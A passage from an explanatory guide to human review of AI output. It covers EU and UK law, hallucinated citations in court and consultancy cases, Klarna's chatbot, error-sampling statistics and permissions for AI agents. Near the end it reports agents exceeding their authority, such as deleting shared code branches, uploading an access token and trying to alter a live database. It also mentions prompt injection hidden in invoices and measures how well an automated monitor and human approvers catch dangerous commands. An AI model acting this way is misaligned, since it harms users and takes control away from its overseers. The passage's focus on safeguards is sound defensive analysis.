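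The article applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee click "approve" as a token gesture. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in final form in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Courts have reached similar conclusions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic, although Uber said its staff had reviewed them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the bank draws strongly on that score in deciding whether to lend. Article 22 may therefore apply to an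 employer that has a chatbot score job applicants and almost always follows the scores, even if a recruiter signs off on each decision.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced it with four new articles, 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. An organisation may now generally let a machine make a significant decision about someone, but it must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The more a decision relies on profiling (automated assessment of the person), the harder it is to show that the human involvement was meaningful.

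Stricter limits remain for health information and other especially sensitive data. The housing office could let an AI decide who gets an ordinary parking permit, as long as an officer hears complaints. Priority for a ground-floor flat depends on medical evidence, so it is much simpler to have an officer decide. The office would generally need the tenant's explicit consent, or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest, before it could leave that decision to an AI.

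### Ordinary uses outside these duties

Most everyday uses of generative AI involve neither a high-risk system nor a significant decision about a person:

| Use | Oversight duty under the EU AI Act | Rules on automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising meeting minutes | No | No |
| Drafting marketing copy or software for an online shop | No | No |
| Stating a rent balance in a letter | No | Usually not |
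| Scoring job applicants | From December 2027 | Yes, if no person really decides |
| Deciding who gets a welfare benefit | From December 2027 | Yes, if no person really decides |

Under the AI Act, the same tool can be high-risk in one use but not in another. A system that only performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting applications into a common format, can be exempt from the high-risk class unless it profiles the applicants. A company that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking CVs may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the system's purpose.

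Two lighter duties apply to some ordinary uses. Every deployer must take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. Before the 2026 amendment softened this duty, it was to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. An organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The organisation can therefore choose to label the text instead of having a person review it.

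Neither a lawyer's brief nor a consultant's report would normally be high-risk under the Act. But in the next two cases, court rules required the lawyers to check their work, and a contract required the consultants to check theirs.

### Invented cases in a US appeals court

On 3 June 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers the western United States, issued an order in *Lnu v. Blanche* disciplining two Californian immigration lawyers. The lawyers, Mike Singh Sethi and William Rounds, had represented a family seeking asylum.

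Sethi's opening brief cited two cases that never existed, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". It also attributed quotations to two real judgments that did not contain them, and the reply brief misdescribed other real cases. The government's lawyers did not point out the invented cases in their answer. Rounds found them while preparing for the hearing.

The firm had unlicensed law graduates write the legal arguments. It prohibited generative AI, according to the two lawyers, and told the graduates to check their own citations. Sethi reviewed and signed the briefs, but no licensed lawyer read the cases cited in them. The graduates were therefore the only check on their own citations, and the ban gave the firm no way to detect that one of them had probably used generative AI.

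Sethi then asked the court to correct "typographical errors" and offered two real cases with similar names, neither of which supported the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded that it was possible. The court found invented cases in two more of Sethi's briefs. The three briefs contained six different invented cases in total. Both lawyers eventually accepted that AI was the probable source.

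The family won its petition, but the court fined each of the lawyers $2,500 and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, their opponents and the judges in all their pending cases. For two years, every filing from the firm must state under penalty of perjury whether its authors used generative AI and, if so, which tool, and must certify that the signing lawyer has personally reviewed it. The court wrote that the penalties were severe because the lawyers had repeatedly lacked candour, and that an early admission might have brought a lighter penalty.

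The court did not punish the use of AI but held that a lawyer breaks the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whether a false citation came from a chatbot or from the lawyer's own head. By signing, a lawyer attests to having reviewed the filing and to being responsible for its accuracy. In its order in *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a district court in the same state similarly expected a supervising lawyer at least to read and understand all filings and check their citations.

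A search in a legal database would have exposed the invented cases. If the brief cited 30 authorities and each search took a minute, this would have taken half an hour, and software could have done most of it. Searching the real judgments for the quoted words would have caught the false quotations in almost as little time. Someone would have had to read the cases to find the misdescribed ones. At ten minutes each, that would have taken five hours and cost $1,500 at $300 an hour for a lawyer's time. These times and prices are assumptions, but the total is well below the two fines, even without counting the six months of lost work.

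Checking that cited cases are described accurately takes longer than checking that they exist, and it is likely to matter more as models improve. The Ninth Circuit warns that misdescribed cases may be more dangerous than invented ones, because a quick look does not catch them. It cites research in which two specialist legal AI tools gave false or unsupported answers to 17% and 33% of test questions. The tests date from 2024, and the court accepts that the rates may have fallen since.

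Under the signature rule, whoever signs a brief must read what it cites, even if a firm that files hundreds of briefs might calculate that an occasional fine is cheaper. Sethi's firm has since hired a licensed lawyer to read all the graduates' drafts, which should catch more errors, but the signer must still read the cited material.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025, and the department published it.

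The report cited a nonexistent book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford in six footnotes, and attributed a nonexistent article to Carolyn Adams. It also quoted a federal judge on the need for evidence before the state reduces someone's entitlements, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Fortune (2025) reports that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, alerted the media.

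In a letter of 2 September to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors arose. The client had agreed to the use of AI to analyse computer code. But just before delivery, Deloitte's team also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations, tasks it regarded as part of publishing. For the citations, staff gave the tool a full list of sources and a style guide. Staff had training in checking outputs against their sources, and their review corrected some errors but missed others.

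A model told to complete a citation, rather than just format its punctuation, has to fill in missing details, and may well invent a title if it doesn't have the real one. The team seems to have checked this step only lightly, which would have been enough for formatting.

The client, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, had also looked at the footnotes. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of broken links and missing page numbers, according to emails in the department's *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), a set of documents released under freedom of information law. She called them formatting issues. The references to Crawford's and Adams's supposed works had no links, so checking links could not have exposed them.

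After the first press enquiry, Deloitte assured the department that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later a journalist asked about the invented quotation. Deloitte's first corrections, like Sethi's, replaced nonexistent works with real ones by the same authors. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with one about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

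The department then checked the report's 141 footnotes line by line and marked more than 40 for review in a spreadsheet. Some contain small slips, such as a wrong year, but about a fifth of the footnotes cite something the department could not find under the details given. Even this careful check was inconsistent. The report gave the wrong number for one Ombudsman's report in five places, and the department flagged the error in three of them but marked the citation as accurate in the other two.

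Opening every cited source would have caught the invented works. At five minutes per footnote and A$200 an hour, this would take about 12 hours and cost about A$2,350. A fuller check, which includes reading enough of each source to see whether it supports the claim, might take 20 minutes per footnote and cost A$9,400 in total. That is about a tenth of the A$97,587 that Deloitte refunded, a figure the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* attributes to the Department of Finance's evidence in the Senate.

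The client could have discovered the problem in less than an hour. A fifth of the footnotes were affected, so an official who looked up the sources for ten random footnotes would have had about a 90% chance of failing to find at least one. This check would not have corrected the report, but a source she couldn't find would have justified sending it back before publication.

Deloitte's two explanations are hard to reconcile. In September it said its review had followed its policies but missed some errors. In an apology of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". In its corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), a companion to the report, it maintains that the changes do not affect the findings. That may be true, since an analysis of software can be right even if its footnotes are wrong, but readers can no longer use the footnotes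 as evidence that the rest is right.

Correcting the report also took time. The department published a revised version in October 2025 and had to replace it in February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers. Losing that place could cost a firm that depends on government contracts far more than the refund.

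### Whether required review shifts the blame

Critics object that a rule requiring human review can protect the organisation more than the public. Madeleine Clare Elish calls the reviewer a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system she barely controls, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies on human oversight of governments' algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed systems.

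Suppose the housing office has an AI rank applicants for ground-floor flats and an officer approve each ranking. She sees a score but not the medical note, has two minutes per case, and needs her manager's consent to change the ranking. If a wheelchair user ends up on the third floor, the approval has her name on it, although she had no real chance of preventing the mistake.

Unclear responsibility makes this more likely. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their main business. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and three considered the AI's provider or developer accountable for it. The researchers drew the sample from their own contacts, so it shows that the confusion exists but not how common it is.

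Defenders of required review reply that it is fair and useful if the reviewer has authority, time and information. The officer must be able to change the ranking herself, without every disagreement counting against her. Her caseload must leave time to review each case properly. She must see the medical note as well as what the AI took into account. The AI Act requires deployers to give reviewers authority, and the European guidelines on Article 22 add that reviewers should consider the relevant data. Neither sets a minimum time for review, though a busy office will probably cut time first.

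The reply is partly right, but reviewers with all three still miss errors, as the tests with doctors showed. The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weak because awareness of the bias does little to prevent it. Green would therefore require the organisation to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before it used the system. Before launch, the housing office would have to measure what share of errors its officers catch when tested on old cases.

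The Ninth Circuit's order shows that required review need not shift blame to junior staff. Sethi had the authority to change the brief and could have looked up every case, but he chose not to. The court rejected his excuse that he had left the citations to subordinates, and it imposed no penalty on the graduates who wrote the drafts. It could do so because the signature rule establishes in advance who is responsible. The housing office can do the same by having the head of service sign for the system, the caseload and the measured error rate. The officer would then be responsible only for mistakes she had the power, the time and the papers to catch.

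## Work in which human review has been reduced or dropped

Much office work has none of the features that call for human review. Telling a shopper whether her payment has arrived, for example, involves no decision about her rights, and she can usually ask again if the answer is wrong. In the earlier example of support replies, checking each reply cost more than it saved. Organisations that reach the same conclusion announce that an AI now does the work and publish the savings, but they rarely say that they have stopped reviewing and usually don't give an error rate.

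### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models in February 2024. The assistant answers customers directly, so the customer is the first person to read each reply. In its first month, according to OpenAI's *Klarna*, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and they rated the assistant as highly as human agents. Repeat inquiries fell by 25%. The estimated gain in profit for 2024 was $40 million.

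None of these figures measures how often the assistant is wrong. OpenAI attributes the fall in repeat inquiries to greater accuracy, which is plausible, but a customer who believes a wrong answer also has no reason to ask again. The comparison with human agents is also unfair if the assistant gets the easier questions.

The savings are also hard to isolate. Klarna's filing for its stock market listing put the assistant's savings in 2024 at $39 million, according to The Information. The newsletter Fintech Takes notes that, in the same filing, customer service and operations costs fell from $287 million in 2022 to $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. That is a drop of $47 million in the year before the assistant's launch and $37 million in the year of the launch. Costs were already falling fast before the launch and might have kept falling without the assistant.

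In May 2025 Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that "what you end up having is lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). The same month, Klarna reported that customer satisfaction had held steady since the launch, according to Customer Experience Dive.

Both statements can be true, because an average can hide a decline in the difficult cases. Suppose nine in ten questions are simple. If satisfaction rises from 80% to 83% on those and falls from 80% to 53% on the rest, the average is still 80%. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described roughly this pattern to Customer Experience Dive, saying that customers had complained of generic answers and that the assistant could not handle more complicated questions.

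Klarna never stopped using its AI assistant, though news coverage often describes the company as having tried AI and given up. OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO* reports Siemiatkowski's reply in 2025 that AI was getting more of the service work. That September he conceded in Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) that Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs with AI and was correcting course. By Klarna's count, the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents by November and had saved $60 million.

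Klarna's customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter of 2025, up from $42 million a year earlier. This rise is compatible with the $60 million figure, which is an estimate of what Klarna would otherwise have spent. Costs rose by 19% while the number of active customers rose by 32%, so the cost per active customer fell by about 10%. The totals don't show how much of that fall came from AI.

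In 2026, Klarna divides customer service between AI and people. In a podcast interview that February, Siemiatkowski described AI as the cheap service that everyone gets and human contact as the "VIP experience", according to Customer Experience Dive. He does not expect AI to replace human service fully (CX Foundation, 2026). Klarna now recruits some agents from among its customers, and they choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. People also still make some of the more consequential decisions. Under the rules in Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, agents can write off a vulnerable customer's debt, and quality assurance teams assess whether the support in such cases was fair.

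Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports that revenue grew by 27% and operating costs by 16%, and attributes this partly to "AI-enabled productivity gains". Klarna evidently still finds the assistant worth having. Its record is good evidence that simple questions can be handled without a human reader and that the company cut too deeply on the others. Outsiders still can't tell how often the assistant gives customers wrong answers.

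### Reversals at other companies

In July 2025, Australia's Commonwealth Bank announced that an AI "voice bot" would replace 45 customer service jobs. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. It then conceded that calls had risen, while managers used overtime and put team leaders on the phones, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs with AI chatbot*. After weeks of pressure from the staff union, the bank reversed the cuts and told Information Age that declaring the jobs redundant had been an error.

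The rise in calls doesn't prove that the bot gave wrong answers, since customers ring a bank for many reasons. But the bank had cut jobs based on a claim about call volume that turned out to be wrong, and even an accurate count of calls is a poor measure of quality.

Ford reversed course on quality control, saying in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for that work fell short of expectations (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts...*). Hiring managers in finance, law, marketing and healthcare also told Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when companies hire, that they had refilled jobs cut because of AI, since the work needed human oversight or skills such as quality control.

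Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common such reversals are. Companies that drop a review without later reversing the decision don't make the news, so these cases can't show how often the decision goes wrong. They suggest that a company should keep a way of bringing people back.

### Translation

Translation services have long based how much they check a machine translation on what the reader will use it for. They may publish it unedited, have a translator correct only what is wrong or incomprehensible (light post-editing), or have a translator make it as good as a human translation (full post-editing). Microsoft has published unedited machine translations of support articles since the early 2000s, with a notice to readers. Someone trying to fix a printer can put up with clumsy grammar, and will soon find out if the instructions don't work.

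Machine translations of European patents are used for searches but not for infringement disputes. The European Patent Office offers them free on its website, where they help an engineer find out whether somebody has already patented her idea, but they have no legal effect. Under the EU regulation on translating unitary patents, which cover much of the EU, a company accused of infringing one can demand a full translation at the patent holder's expense. The regulation's preamble rules out machine translation for this purpose. If the dispute is about damages, the court must also consider whether the company could have known of the infringement before it received the full translation.

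The same regulation plans to phase out a requirement for human translation. For now, the owner of a new unitary patent must file one human translation of the whole text, for information only. By 2029 an independent committee must evaluate whether good machine translation is available in all the EU's official languages, and the European Commission can then propose ending the requirement. But the requirement lapses in 2035 even if the committee finds the translations poor. An organisation that withdraws its own review would do better to base the decision on measured quality, without a fixed end date.

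A housing office can also decide how much to review a machine translation by how it will be used. An officer who receives a letter in Polish can use an unedited translation to see which team should handle it. A web page about bin collections needs a translator to check the days and addresses. A tenancy agreement needs a full edit or a human translation, because it binds a tenant who may not be able to compare it with the original.

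### Internal drafts and summaries

Review of internal drafts mostly disappears without anyone deciding to drop it. OpenAI reports that 90% of Klarna's employees, including most of the legal team, use its generative AI tools daily, but gives no figure for how much of the output anyone checks. The Australian Department of Finance's disclosure rule implies that some unchecked content may circulate if readers know what it is.

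Leaving such drafts unchecked is often reasonable. Suppose an AI summarises the housing office's weekly meeting, 5% of the summaries contain a mistake that costs colleagues 30 minutes, and a reviewer would catch 60% of those. A check then saves

0.05 × 0.60 × 30 = 0.9 minutes

on average. If it takes five minutes, the office is better off without it. Several people who were at the meeting will read the summary anyway, and they can spot a mistake more cheaply than a stranger could.

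A mistake about a tenant's arrears does little harm in meeting notes but could do a great deal if someone copies it into her case file. The office can therefore require anyone who copies an AI summary into a case file, sends it outside the office or bases a decision on it to compare the relevant part with the source first. For this to work, the summary needs a label and a link to the recording or document it summarises. The label is easily lost when someone copies a single paragraph, so case files should probably have a field for the source of each entry.

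### A controlled test in breast screening

Klarna and the bank changed their service for everyone, so nobody can say what would have happened otherwise. A Swedish trial of breast screening avoided this problem by assigning about 106,000 women at random to two groups (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity...*). In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, an AI determined whether one radiologist or two read the images, and also helped them detect cancers.

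| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The first row gives the catch rate, which is the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found at screening or diagnosed by doctors before the next screening was due. The difference was statistically significant, but it did not appear for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. Interim results had already shown a 44% cut in radiologists' reading workload, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). If every woman would otherwise have two readings, a 44% cut leaves about 112 readings per 100 women, so roughly 88 women have one reading and 12 have two.

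The third row shows the cancers that nobody saw at the time. The trial mainly aimed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in these cancers. They were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The decrease may be due to chance, but the interval excludes a rise of more than 20%.

This is strong evidence that an organisation can remove part of a human review without missing more errors, but it applies to a narrow arrangement. The AI was a specialised imaging system, Transpara 1.7.0, not a general chatbot (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact...*). A radiologist still read every woman's images, so the trial does not support removing the last reader. It also can't separate the effect of dropping a reading from the effect of the AI's help with detection.

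An office can copy the Swedish study's method more easily than it can reproduce the result. For a few months, it can send a random half of its letters through the old review and the other half through the reduced one, then compare the errors found later in each half. This comparison will not detect small differences in rare errors, because that takes a very large sample. The Swedish researchers needed about 106,000 women to measure an outcome that affects fewer than two in 1,000.

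### Measuring errors before withdrawing review

If the housing office now wants to stop reading every rent letter, it first has to measure errors while the full review is still running. A specialist checks a random sample of the AI's drafts before officers edit them, because tenants will receive the drafts unedited once the review ends.

If 5% of drafts are wrong and officers catch 62% of those, 1.9% of the letters tenants receive are wrong, compared with 5% without review. On 400 letters a day, dropping review would raise the number of wrong letters from about 8 to 20, assuming the officers had time to review them all properly. The office should probably keep its review for now. If software that compares every sum and date with the records cut the error rate in drafts to 1%, tenants would get 4 wrong letters a day without review and about 1.5 with it, and dropping review would be much easier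 to defend.

The office should also decide, before it sees the results, which errors count as severe and what rate of other errors it will accept. It can keep reviewing letters about eviction or large arrears before they are sent, whatever the results for other letters.

Then it can move to sampling in steps, such as checking half the ordinary letters one month and a tenth the month after, much as Utah's prescription pilot moves from reviewing every case to reviewing 5–10%. Software should choose the letters at random, because officers will tend to pick short ones. It is best to check the chosen letters before they go out, since this takes no more work than checking them afterwards and any mistakes can be corrected before the tenants get them.

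### What 300 letters without an error prove

If a share p of all letters is wrong, the chance that 300 random letters contain no error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For an error rate of 1%, this is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049.

An office with an error rate of 1% or more would therefore have less than a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 letters. If it finds none, it can be 95% confident, as with the redacted texts, that its rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, dividing 3 by the number of letters gives nearly the same upper limit as the full calculation, so the limit for 600 letters is about 0.5%. One error among 300 letters raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

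The 1% limit assumes that the checker notices every error in the letters she reads. If she notices only 62% of errors, her 300 letters count as about 186, and the limit rises to 1.6%. If she notices a third, as the doctors with the faulty messages did, it rises to 3%. The office should therefore occasionally plant a few errors in the sample to measure how many she notices. It should also give her more than the four minutes of an ordinary review, which it has time for because she reads so few letters.

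The result also holds only for letters like those in the sample. A clean sample from February doesn't cover the letters about the rent increase in April.

### Why sampling is too weak for rare severe harm

The office sends 400 letters each working day, or about 100,000 a year. The clean sample is compatible with an error rate just below 1%, which would mean almost 1,000 wrong letters a year. That may be tolerable if the errors are misspelt street names, but not if they make families give up their homes.

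Suppose one letter in 10,000 does severe harm, which means ten a year. A sample of 300 has only about a 3% chance of including such a letter, so in 97 samples out of 100 the office would find nothing and might conclude that all was well. Ruling out a rate that low takes far more checking:

| Severe error rate to rule out | Letters without a severe error needed | Checking time at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
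| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 20 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 200 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,000 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 20,000 hours |

The third row is more than a year's work for one officer, and the office would probably have a new model before she finished, so a random sample is the wrong method here. It makes more sense to work out which letters could do severe harm and have a person keep reviewing those. The office can also test the AI on invented cases that are much harder than usual, such as a tenant with two accounts or a payment that arrived on the day of the deadline. Passing these tests doesn't establish an error rate, but a failure shows at once that the AI isn't ready to work unreviewed.

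### Deciding when review returns

Before the office withdraws any review, it should decide how many errors will bring back full review, because afterwards it will be easy to find reasons to wait another month. For example, if it accepts an error rate of 1% and checks 300 letters a month, it would expect about three errors and could decide to restore full review if it finds seven in a month.

If the true rate stays at 1%, seven or more errors will turn up by chance in about one month in 30. If the rate rises to 3%, there is about an 80% chance that the rule will bring review back within one month, and about a 96% chance within two. The office can act as soon as the seventh error appears, without waiting for the month to end. A lower limit would detect a rise sooner but cause more false alarms. A single severe error should bring back full review for that type of letter at once, even if the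 sample contains fewer than seven errors.

At four minutes a letter, checking the sample takes 20 hours a month, while reviewing all 8,000 letters would take more than 530. The office would still keep most of the saving if it checked the sample much more slowly and carefully.

Results from the old model don't apply to a new one, so the office has to start again. Before the change, it can test the new version on a saved set of past cases whose right answers it knows. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies on controlling AI systems in everyday use, describes software that automatically blocks an update that fails to meet a set standard. After the change, officers review every letter until they have checked at least 300, and they return to sampling only if the error rate is still acceptable. This is easier with a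 tool that lets the office choose when to update. If the provider changes the model without notice, the office can detect a problem only through its regular sample.

Quality can also decline while the model stays the same. Nirujan and colleagues point out that a system's results can get worse when its input data change, even if nothing visibly fails and processor and memory use look normal. The housing office should therefore return to full review of the affected letters when it adopts a new rent database, rewords its instructions to the AI or starts handling a new kind of tenancy. The review also found that many of the studies only proposed designs or built prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic conditions. An office that buys an automatic alarm should therefore test it with deliberately wrong letters before relying on it.

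Restoring review also takes people who can do it. The three officers in the earlier example have time to check 270 letters a day properly, but the tool now produces 400. If the alarm goes off, the office must either limit the tool to 270 letters a day or have trained colleagues ready to help. Otherwise it will be short of staff, as the Commonwealth Bank was when team leaders had to answer the phones. Sharing the monthly sample among all three officers, at 100 letters each, at least keeps them in practice.

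## Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent acts as well as writes, so it can do harm before it produces anything for a person to read, whereas a wrong letter does no harm until somebody sends it. Suppose the housing office gives an agent the invoices from its repair firms. The agent reads each invoice, drafts replies to the firms' questions, changes their bank details when they move to a new account, and pays them. When it then reports that it has paid 60 invoices, an officer can find out which payments were wrong but may not get the money back.

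An agent can also read data at each step. Like an assistant that searches the office's files, an agent looking for a missing flat number may open a tenant's medical note and send the text to the provider. The office's data rules therefore have to cover everything the agent's account can open.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared code repository. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended. Someone who reviewed only the finished code could easily have missed these actions.

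Users report similar trouble. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, of which 17.2% describe destructive actions and 6.6% describe unauthorised access. The complaints show what can go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because nobody has verified them or counted the tasks that went well.

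### Sorting actions into four permissions

An organisation can decide what an AI agent may do by asking three questions about each action: whether anyone can undo it, whom it reaches, and what data it involves. If the answers call for different levels of permission, the strictest applies.

| Permission | Can the office undo it? | Whom does it reach? | What data does it touch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Yes, at once | Nobody but the agent | Data already approved for this tool |
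| Allowed and logged | Yes, with some work | The office's own staff | Data already approved for this tool |
| Approval needed | Only with difficulty | People outside the office | Confidential data, for an approved purpose |
| Forbidden | No, and the harm could be severe | Anyone who relies on a safeguard the action would remove | Data that may not go into this tool |

For the invoice agent, the answers might be:

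| Action | Undo | Reach | Data | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice mailbox | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Prices, approved for this tool | Allowed |
| Draft a reply | At once | Nobody yet | The same | Allowed |
| Enter an invoice in the accounts | With some work | Finance staff | The same | Allowed and logged |
| Send a reply | No, but a second email can correct it | The supplier | The same | Approval needed |
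| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | The supplier | Bank details | Approval needed |
| Make a payment | Only with difficulty | The supplier | Bank details | Approval needed |
| Open tenants' files | Not once the text has left | Tenants | Medical and other personal data | Forbidden |
| Change its own permissions or delete its log | Perhaps never | The whole office | Audit records | Forbidden |

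Changing a supplier's bank details is the most dangerous action in the table because it looks harmless. Someone can undo the change by retyping the old account number, and a later payment to a familiar supplier looks routine. But together, the change and the payment can send thousands of pounds to a thief who emailed a fake invoice with the note "please use our new account". The thief may also hide instructions to the agent in the invoice, much as in the email attack on Copilot.

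An officer has to check the new account number by ringing the supplier on the telephone number in the original contract. Comparing the account number with the invoice isn't enough, because the two will match. The office should also block payments to the new account until she has confirmed it, and the agent must not be able to record that confirmation. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) applies the same separation to software, so an agent that writes code cannot approve its release.

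The office can relax a row's approval requirement if another limit contains the harm. It might let the agent pay invoices under £200 without approval if they match an order and the supplier's account has not changed for three months. It would also need a daily limit, say £5,000, because 500 wrong payments of £190 would cost £95,000. A confidence threshold like READY's could add some protection, but only if it is applied before the payment.

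Written instructions are a weak way to enforce limits on an agent. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose a design in which separate software checks the agent's tool calls and data access as they happen, so the limits don't depend on the agent obeying them. A small office can get much of the benefit from ordinary account settings. If the agent's login opens only the invoice mailbox and the bank refuses its payments above £200, even a confused or hijacked agent can't exceed those limits.

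### Approval fatigue

If an office that was nervous about its agent required approval for every step, an officer overseeing 60 invoices a day, with eight steps each, would get 480 requests a day. People who get this many tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue.

The best figures on how often users approve an agent's actions come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it asked for approval by default before every file change and command. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August, gives a figure of 97%.

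A high approval rate, like a low override rate, doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands may have been safe. But Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through the session, each tester got a request to approve a clearly dangerous command, which the system would never have run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

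Anthropic ran the same commands past its "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those that seem dangerous or unauthorised. It blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Adding a person to approve or refuse every request would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

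The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did well. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison was not randomised, and people may choose manual approval for their riskier work.

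The automated check also does worse on less obvious cases. In Anthropic's March test it missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, and with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for instance, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic conceded in March that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

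People also switch off approval requests when they get too many, much as staff can turn to personal accounts when chatbots are banned. About 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off either all approval requests or those about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with requests off.

Users pay more attention to larger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections will be matters of taste, but they show that people read the plans. The housing office should therefore ask its officer fewer questions and give her time to answer them. At ten seconds each, 480 requests take 80 minutes a day. If the permission table leaves her 20 requests (12 larger payments, seven replies and one change of bank details), she can spend four minutes on each in the same time.

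The officer's screen should show the sum, the order, and the old and new account numbers, all taken from the office's records. The agent's explanation can come below them or be left out. Anthropic similarly hides an agent's own messages from its automated check, so that the agent can't use them to get something approved.

### How developers oversee their agents

Software developers have used agents at work for longer than most people, so their habits suggest what other offices can expect. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. All 17 used agents for work at least weekly, and most had at least seven years' programming experience.

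The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. They rarely watched the agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. The review was the hardest part, because the agents produced so much code and the developers hadn't written it. If they asked the agent to fix one fault, they felt they had to read everything again in case it had changed something else. They used four shortcuts to get through the review.

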